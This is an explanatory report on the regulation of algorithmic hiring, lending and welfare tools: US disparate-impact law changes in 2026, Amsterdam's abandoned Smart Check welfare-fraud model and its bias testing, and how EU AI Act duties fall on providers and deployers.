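Businesses said the 2024 act's risk-management and assessment duties were too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. A company with 60 employees and one purchased screening tool would have needed a risk programme, a yearly assessment and a public statement about its AI systems, even if the vendor had already tested the tool thoroughly. It would also have had to guess what "reasonable care" meant until the attorney general or a court explained it.

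Polis's more basic objection, which he raised with legislators when he signed the 2024 act, was that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. His description fits many laws, but federal employment law has covered unintended results since 1971.

Civil rights groups want companies to check a tool before it affects people, as the ACLU's researchers recommended in New York. Applicants cannot see how a tool treats anyone else. Under Colorado's new act, a rejected woman can learn that software scored her and ask a person to look again, but even an accurate explanation of her own rejection would not show her that the software passes, say, 30% of men and 20% of women.

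Businesses can also reply that, as in New York, a testing duty can produce very little when companies decide for themselves whether it applies. Colorado's 2024 act was stronger in that it covered more tools and required companies to respond to the risks, but it would have helped applicants only if companies tested honestly or the attorney general asked to see their work.

### The Justice Department's opinion on hiring

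The federal changes followed Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate impact liability. In February 2026 the chair of the EEOC, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as her agency applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied on 9 June that they were not. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), proposes a narrower reading of the statute with three limits on liability, rather than calling for it to be struck down.

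Suppose a warehouse uses a tool that favours applicants who live nearby. It advances 300 of 500 white applicants and 180 of 500 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.60. On the usual reading of Title VII, the employer would have to show business necessity, perhaps with evidence that nearby workers stay longer.

Under the Office's reading, the preference for nearby applicants only has to be a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Common requirements such as aptitude tests, background checks and even SAT scores are presumed to be job-related. An employer could probably defend the preference without producing any records.

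The applicants would also have to prove that this preference, and not some other part of the hiring process, caused the gap. That is difficult with a model that combines hundreds of inputs. Under an exception in Title VII, a court may treat the process as a single practice if the applicants can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

Finally, the applicants would have to identify an alternative that has less disparate impact and works "just as well", taking cost into account. If cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails. An alternative hiring model with the same small loss of accuracy as Upstart's fairer lending model would almost certainly fail this test.

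### What the federal changes bind

Federal agencies have long treated the Office's opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them. Applicants must first file a complaint with the EEOC and do not need its agreement to sue. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, so it does not directly help Workday against its largest group of claimants.

| Change in 2026 | What it governs | What remains |
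|---|---|---|
| Justice Department opinion, 9 June | How federal agencies read Title VII | The statute, court precedents, private lawsuits and age claims |
| EEOC withdrawal of guidance, 30 June | The agency's advice on voluntary affirmative action | Title VII's rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact |
| Amended credit rule, 21 July | Lenders' duties under the federal credit regulation | The ban on intentional discrimination, housing law and state law |
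| EEOC votes, 8 December | The hiring guidelines' selection standards and companies' workforce reports | Title VII liability, and state and city rules |

The guidance that the EEOC withdrew on 30 June concerned plans in which employers voluntarily consider race or sex to correct an imbalance, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. The withdrawal did not cover the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on the agency's written interpretations, but new plans can no longer rely on this one. In October the agency also revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. Employers that automatically screen out people with criminal records are still subject to Title VII, but they no longer have the agency's explanation of how to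 comply with it.

The 1978 guidelines lasted until December. In October, the White House was already reviewing a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. TrustList reports that liability under Title VII continues after the vote. At the same time, the Associated Press reports in *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), the commission stopped requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the make-up of their workforces, ending a 60-year-old rule. Hsu (2026) explains in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the agency had used those reports to look for signs of discrimination. Without them, it will depend more on workers and applicants to notice and report problems.

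The credit rule goes further than the Justice Department's opinion because it changes a binding regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statute behind the regulation, still lets borrowers sue. But it also protects lenders that follow the bureau's rules in good faith, so a borrower who relies on disparate impact now has a much weaker case. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015.

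### Whether an outcome gap should count

The Office begins its argument with the Constitution, which forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push private companies into doing so. Few people would dispute this. The Office then says that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, which is largely true. An employer with enough applicants will almost always find a significant gap somewhere.

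The Office then argues, more controversially, that employers who can be sued over such gaps will make decisions by race to avoid them. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009 because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

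The New Haven case shows that employers do face this pressure, but courts already forbid them to respond as the city did without strong evidence. Employers can also often close a gap without deciding anything by race. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact, the company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Dropping such requirements helps every capable applicant who lacks a diploma, including white applicants.

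The pressure depends on how hard a requirement is to justify. The Office has a good point about the 1978 guidelines, which listed 34 essential items of documentation for the most common kind of study linking a test to job performance. A small employer might well find it easier to adjust its results than to produce such a study. That is a reason to simplify the paperwork, but the Office goes much further.

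The opinion concludes that a gap in outcomes should count only as evidence of intent. If an employer has no plausible reason for a requirement that excludes far more Black applicants, or refuses an equally good alternative, a court may infer that the employer meant to exclude them. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance", according to the Justice Department. *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (Hill, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates fear the opinion will make workplace discrimination harder to prove.

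The advocates' concern is especially strong for software, because a tool can exclude people without anyone intending it. A model trained on a company's past hiring may learn to prefer applicants who played certain sports at college, possibly without anyone knowing. Comparing outcomes is often the only way to find such a rule, and if the rule has nothing to do with the job, the company is also losing good applicants.

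Current law favours the advocates. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and required employers to prove "business necessity", which the Office reads to mean little more than "helpful". The Office relies heavily on Supreme Court rulings about housing and voting, and the Court expressly left the constitutional question open in the New Haven case. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect.

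The Supreme Court may soon give some guidance. On 19 October it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, according to the civil rights research organisation PRRAC (2026). Parents in Maryland say a race-neutral admissions policy for selective middle schools is designed to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. A lower court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not under-represented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether people who allege intentional discrimination through a neutral policy must show that the policy disproportionately harmed their group (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

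Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests the ruling could affect employment law. If the parents win, a company that picks a model because it narrows a racial gap may face more claims that its motive was discriminatory, even if no group does worse than its share of applicants would predict. News reports up to early December mention no lawsuit challenging the Justice Department's opinion. The opinion's reading of Title VII is more likely to reach a court as an employer's defence.

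### Whether to go on testing

A compliance officer whose company uses one screening tool across the country may have to publish impact ratios by race and sex every year for jobs in New York City. In California, good testing can help the company's defence, and a lack of testing can count against it. Colorado will require neither an audit nor an assessment, but the company can still be liable there if the tool discriminates. The EEOC now regards pressure to correct racial gaps as a cause of discrimination.

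The Justice Department's opinion does not forbid employers to measure outcomes, and it accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. The risk comes from how an employer acts on the results. Under the opinion, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But the opinion would also let a court infer discrimination when an employer refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial gap. An employer can hardly find such an alternative without comparing outcomes by race, and the opinion leaves unclear how the employer could then adopt it safely.

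In the New Haven case, the city discarded the exam results after candidates had taken the exam and knew what they stood to lose. The Supreme Court said that employers may still consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. It is therefore legally safer for the compliance officer to compare several versions of a tool before launch, choose one that predicts performance well, and apply it to everyone in the same way. Changing scores or cutoffs by race after people have applied would be far riskier.

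She can also start with the tests that carry the least legal risk. A comparison by age is useful because the opinion does not affect age claims, and applicants are pursuing them against Workday. Comparing results for résumés that differ only in the name tests for disparate treatment, which federal agencies still oppose. She should check for bias in both directions, since the Office stresses that Title VII protects majority groups equally, and recent language models have often favoured Black or female names.

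Companies that stop testing may still face state enforcement. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included a failure to test its AI underwriting for disparate impact. One disputed input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, similar to the education data that caused trouble for Upstart. The settlement required Earnest to test its models, and the later change to the federal credit rule did not alter Massachusetts law.

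A company that keeps testing but writes less down would be unable to show a state regulator what it had checked, or a federal one that it had a business reason for its choice. If the compliance officer recommends dropping college rankings from a model, she should record whether they predicted performance and what happened to each group's selection rate without them. A lawyer may suggest mentioning only the first finding, even if the second was her main reason. Leaving out the second might look safer to a federal agency, but it would mislead anyone who later relied on the record, including a court.

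## Amsterdam: a welfare fraud model built to be fair and then abandoned

From 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and planned from the start to test it for unequal outcomes. Staff tested the model for bias, compared it with caseworkers and corrected it. In 2023 they tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications and found that the bias had changed direction, and the city abandoned the project.

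Outsiders know an unusual amount about what happened. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), researchers have independently evaluated few of the AI systems that public bodies use, but Amsterdam gave its code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports on request. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only the totals, as Lighthouse Reports explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results. The journalists had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city did not get exactly the same results when it re-ran parts of its own analysis.

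### Why the city wanted a model

A caseworker reads every welfare application in Amsterdam and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may wait longer for money during an investigation, which can end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a corrected form. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The figures come from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, and he said the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

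The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people may have to repay benefits they were not entitled to.

Officials also knew how badly such projects had gone elsewhere in the Netherlands. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A year earlier, a court in The Hague had ruled that SyRI, another national system for finding welfare fraud, was unlawful. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Bodaar and his colleagues wanted to show that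 a city could do better.

### How the model worked and what a flag led to

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution from each variable, adds them up and converts the total into a score. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, had raised or lowered her score, which is very hard with most machine-learning models.

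The model used 15 variables, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The team left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

The team trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations and chose to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that its staff had applied this label subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records can reproduce old prejudices. If caseworkers had more often been wrong about one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag that group's applications more often.

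The training records also differed from the applications the model would screen. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, one enforcement worker then checked whether the application needed investigation. If it did, a second worker investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision. Staff received training and written instructions on how not to rely too heavily on the model. Caseworkers could also send investigators applications that the model had not flagged.

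These steps protected applicants well against being wrongly refused benefits, but less well against being needlessly investigated, because only the first check came before an investigation, and by then the model had already marked the application as suspicious.

### What welfare recipients objected to

The city assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. But the project did not get approval from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and representatives of groups that support them.

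City staff presented the model to the Council in late 2021, explaining its purpose, its variables and the bias analysis. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said members wanted to know whether the model would be to their advantage or disadvantage. They remained unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop.

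Its reasons appear in a project history on openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site. Members argued that treating a person's year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. They objected that the city was using residents' data in algorithms without enough transparency or democratic control. They also thought the intrusion was disproportionate, since by their figures only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

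In response, the team removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and took more care over personal data. These changes improved the model but did not address the Council's objection to the project itself. Paul de Koning, the consultant who later managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may have been right, but the members had practical concerns. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would hide behind the technology and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

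Bias tests could not determine whether the city should overrule the people it planned to score. City officials decided to go ahead, and elected council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said they were "being informed" and had no vote.

The Participation Council no longer exists. The municipality withdrew the regulation behind it in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. Until the city has a new system, it is to consult organisations that represent welfare recipients.

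### Choosing a definition of fairness

The city had to choose how to define equal treatment. The figures Lighthouse Reports published for the original model show how much that choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
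| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch citizens on three of the four measures. The exception was the false discovery rate, which was higher for Dutch citizens, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Equalising one measure would generally leave or create gaps in others because the groups had different base rates.

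The city chose the false positive share. Officials had considered how a needless investigation affects a person and wanted every group to bear this burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because it dealt mainly with how efficient the model's predictions were.

That is a reasonable argument, but it does not explain why the city preferred the false positive share to the false positive rate, which also counts needless investigations. The two can give quite different results. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, the model would have met the city's standard. But a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared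 with 26% for a Dutch one, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation.

The city's measure makes sense to someone who sees the burden as falling on a whole community, but an applicant who filled in the form correctly is more likely to care about the false positive rate.

### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

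People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The team also measured bias in its own caseworkers' decisions, so the city could tell whether the model was worse than the existing process. Organisations rarely do this before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' mistakes disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse concluded that, overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

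The team knew the project would end unless it could correct the bias, so it tried reweighting, which makes some training cases count more and others less. In a common version, each case's weight is the number of cases with the same nationality and outcome that one would expect if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. An invented set of 200 past investigations shows the calculation.

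| Past cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigation | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western, did not need it | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, did not need it | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group appears to have needed investigation. Variables that merely separate the two nationalities are therefore less useful to the model. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. Nationality influenced the training but was never an input, as with race in the search for a fairer Upstart model.

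Whether reweighting corrects the data depends on why the groups differed in the records. If past investigators had been harsher on non-Western applicants, reweighting removes some of the investigators' prejudice. But if those applicants had made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, it obscures a real difference. The records alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the team had to use its own judgement.

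The reweighting worked by the city's measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications for investigation. De Koning, who joined around this time, took the results as permission to continue.

The team corrected only for nationality, an understandable priority after the childcare benefits scandal, and the bias against men persisted. The gap in false discovery rates widened substantially. Lighthouse also found that full-time parents, whom the first model had already been more likely to flag wrongly, fared worse after the correction. The city had not looked at parenthood, even though its old scorecard had used it as a risk factor.

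Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that the corrected model might still be unfair to subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. An auditor cannot test every possible subgroup, so whoever sets the limit also decides which groups will go unprotected.

### The live pilot

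Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. The entry is now marked "out of use" but still contains both claims.

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, and from June to August according to Lighthouse. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

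Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the first test. The number of investigations also went up, although the city had hoped for fewer investigations, with more of them ending in rejection. Lighthouse Reports found that the chance of identifying an application that needed investigating had barely changed.

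The training data probably caused the increase. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, so the model greatly overestimated how many real applications had problems, and a cutoff of 0.56 sent too many people to the investigators. The city could have fixed this by raising the cutoff. Lighthouse found the change in the direction of bias much harder to explain.

Chance may explain part of the gap, but it is impossible to tell from the percentages without the head counts. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

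The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The site gives no figures. Lighthouse's analysis of performance is more convincing because it uses counts of correct and incorrect flags, although those counts also came from the city. The two accounts differ less on bias than they seem to, because a short pilot can show a gap without providing firm evidence of how the model would behave later.

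The pilot's design weakened the comparison between the model and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two methods. If so, any comparison depends on results from earlier applicants, who may have differed from those in the pilot. A stronger design would have had caseworkers and the model screen the same applications independently.

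The live model, like the caseworkers, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the application had not needed investigation. If staff were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals, those groups would show more wrongful flags whether a model or a caseworker had flagged them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the first model had more often wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch nationals. But the city measured bias using the judgement of staff who might themselves be biased, which is a reason for caution about every figure in the case.

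### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the municipality and the city council to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it was useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. De Koning accepted that the city could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

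Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot later that month. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and he concluded that the model could not meet this condition with certainty. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The final evaluation went to a council committee in February 2024, and members asked for a further technical session in March. On 17 April the council agreed with his decision.

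No test of 1,600 applications could meet a standard of certainty, and neither could any caseworker. Another year of testing would have narrowed the estimates, but Groot Wassink would still have had to decide how much remaining risk he could ask welfare applicants to accept, and whether the city should run the experiment on people who had little choice but to apply.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a conversation with a colleague about using the money to hire people who could speak to residents in person.

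### Whether the city should score applicants at all

The case can be seen as a success for auditing. The city tested the model in conditions close to real use, found that it did not perform as promised and stopped before its use became routine. Many of the audits in New York had no such effect. It helped that the official with the power to stop the model was elected, would have to defend it in public and did not depend on its launch for his job. But the Participation Council had recommended stopping 20 months earlier, before the city had used the model on any live applications, and the city's own analysis missed the bias against parents.

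De Zwart thinks the tests addressed the wrong problem. He acknowledged that the city had used every recommended tool, including the bias test and the human rights assessment, but said it had still continued with something "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government can legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what a person will do. Equalising every error rate would not answer this objection, which applies as much to people the model scores correctly as to those it gets wrong.

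Amnesty International takes a similar position. It wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them before a ban is in place, according to van Trigt's article *Amnesty International* (2026) for the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that audits systems for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, provided that the system does not use protected characteristics. The EU AI Act regulates many high-risk systems in public services without banning them.

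The problem with a ban is that the city will still check applications. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated people equally but intruded on everyone. Any method that investigates fewer people needs a way to choose them, and a caseworker's suspicion is also a prediction based on past cases. A ban is easier to defend if software makes such suspicion harder to challenge, as Kroon believes, or if the city should be checking much less.

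De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would also use personal data and make mistakes, and could overlook some groups. But someone it wrongly selected might only receive an unnecessary letter, which is much less harmful than an investigation. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, and on constant demands for paperwork.

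IJmker praised the staff for their care but thought the many procedures had obscured political questions, such as what kinds of profiling the city considers justified. The council debated Smart Check in detail only after the alderman had stopped it. If council members had settled those questions in 2019, the team would have known whether to build the model, and which groups and errors mattered most.

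### The caseworkers who remained

When the city stopped the model, the work went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes had affected women and Dutch nationals more often in the city's own tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept. He said the cancellation felt "a bit like no decision", although it was a decision to keep a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always maintained this, but she did not consider it a reason to add a model.

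There is some reason to test software more strictly than caseworkers, because one faulty model screens every application in the same way, whereas caseworkers differ and can explain their decisions. But that does not justify testing caseworkers so little. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times.

In 2024, officials at Gemeente Amsterdam drafted a letter for Groot Wassink to send to the city council, titled *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. They wrote that they could not prevent bias because everyone has it. They added that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take courses on dealing with differences between people. The second check may catch individual mistakes, but two colleagues who share a prejudice will probably agree.

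Complaints are not much help either. Residents made 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated them between 2021 and 2023. The city did not sort these by type, and since 2020 it had recorded only four whose descriptions mentioned discrimination. A person under investigation, like a rejected job applicant, cannot see how others were treated.

The most useful proposal in the draft letter is a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Suppose random checks found problems in 5% of applications from Dutch and non-Dutch applicants alike, but caseworkers were sending 6% of Dutch applications and 9% of non-Dutch applications to investigators. That would be good evidence that caseworkers were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants. Random checks would also reveal problems in applications that nobody had thought suspicious, which records of past investigations cannot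 do. Their results would therefore have been better training data for Smart Check than those records.

To measure the bias this way, however, investigators would have to examine people whom nobody suspects, most of whom would turn out to have done nothing wrong. Small groups would need proportionally more checks for the results to be reliable. Before the pilot could begin, someone at the city would have to decide how many needless investigations were justified to find out which people were subject to the other needless ones.

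## The EU AI Act: turning legal text into a team's tasks

Amsterdam decided for itself which fairness tests Smart Check had to pass. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon oblige companies and public bodies to do some of this work. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the rest fall on the deployer, which uses it. When an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

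The Act mostly describes what a team must achieve, such as "sufficiently representative" data, and leaves the method open, so someone at the vendor has to turn that phrase into a task with a deadline.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices.

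These duties do not apply to a tool that is on the market before the relevant date until its provider significantly changes the design, even if new customers buy it later. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027, just before the duties apply. Somebody will later have to decide whether an update counts as a significant change. For example, replacing the language model behind a product might change which applicants it favours without changing how the product looks.

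A provider can also conclude that its tool isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must then document its reasons before selling the tool and register it in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the documented reasons. New York's hiring law doesn't require such a record.

### Five duties and who carries them

| Article | Who has the duty | Task for a recruitment tool | Document | Person in charge |
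|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Work out whom the ranking could harm, set test thresholds, reduce the risks | Risk register and test report | Product manager |
| 10, data governance | Provider | Check whether past hiring records are biased or leave groups out | Record of the data and of the bias check | Lead data scientist |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Let recruiters see the tool's limits and overrule it | Design notes and instructions for use | Product designer |
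| 26, deployer's duties | Employer | Train reviewers, monitor the tool, keep logs, inform staff and applicants | Training records, monitoring reports and notices | Head of recruitment |
| 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Describe who could suffer harm and what would happen then | Assessment for the regulator | Compliance officer |

The Act gives each duty to an organisation, which chooses its own staff, so the last column shows only one sensible arrangement.

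An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the first three duties as well. The chatbot's developer then has to supply technical information and access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### What the provider has to decide

*Article 9* of the Act requires a provider to identify the "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse. One foreseeable misuse of a recruitment tool is that a recruiter reads only the first page of the ranking. The provider must also reduce the risks, test the tool before selling it, and keep reviewing it while it is in use.

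The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppose a vendor decides in January that women's selection rate among the top 20 candidates must be at least 90% of men's, and in March finds that the ratio is 84%. The vendor can't then look for another measure that the tool passes, as some practitioners do. But the Act doesn't specify a measure or a threshold, so the tool would have passed if the vendor had chosen 80% in January.

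After these steps, the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, or to whom the risk must be acceptable. It requires the provider to reduce risks through the design of the system "in as far as technically feasible", which is demanding if read literally. However, the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, so a provider could argue that an expensive fix isn't reasonable. The Act doesn't settle what counts as reasonable, and Upstart and its monitor disagreed about a similar question.

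The European Commission's *Article 10* covers training and testing data. The provider must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take "appropriate measures" against any it finds. It must also state what it assumes the data measure, which is especially useful in recruitment. A vendor that trains a tool on past hiring decisions assumes that employers hired the most suitable people. Once the data scientist writes that down, she has to ask whether the recruiters were fair. The data must also suit the place where customers will use the tool, so records from German engineering firms may be a poor guide to nurses applying to Spanish hospitals.

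If a provider does not train a model, these rules apply only to its test data. The quality of that data matters even more in this case, because the team may know little about how another company trained the model. The team needs test applications that resemble the ones its customers receive, with enough people in each group.

No outside auditor has to check any of this for a recruitment tool. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessment body. Unlike New York's law, none of the five articles requires anyone to publish selection rates, so rejected applicants may never see the test results. National bodies that enforce equality law could still see them, because they can request a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act.

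### What the employer has to decide

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires an employer to assign oversight of a high-risk AI system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The employer must tell staff and their representatives before using such a system at work, and must tell applicants if it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's rights, it must inform the vendor and the regulator and stop using the system.

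Suppose an employer finds in its busiest month that the tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, a ratio of 0.70. The Act sets no numerical threshold for suspending the tool, so the head of recruitment has to decide whether the gap is large enough and the numbers reliable enough to justify doing so. She may never see the gap, because employers have to monitor a tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", and if the vendor's instructions don't mention comparing groups, many employers probably won't compare them.

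Employers must keep the tool's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. An employer that deletes them after six months could not do a yearly comparison like New York's, but data protection law may limit how long it can keep them.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a further assessment from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that buys a recruitment tool therefore needs one, although a supermarket chain buying the same tool does not. The council must describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool could affect, the specific harms those groups could face, who will oversee the tool and how people can complain. It must then send the results to the regulator.

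The assessment does not have to include any measurements, so its value depends on whether the person writing it thinks of the right groups. Amsterdam's staff, for example, did not think of parents. The 2026 amendment saves work by letting organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessment, but a privacy officer may have written that document without considering unequal outcomes.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

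A tester usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of ethnicity and other "special categories" of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a vendor can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules.

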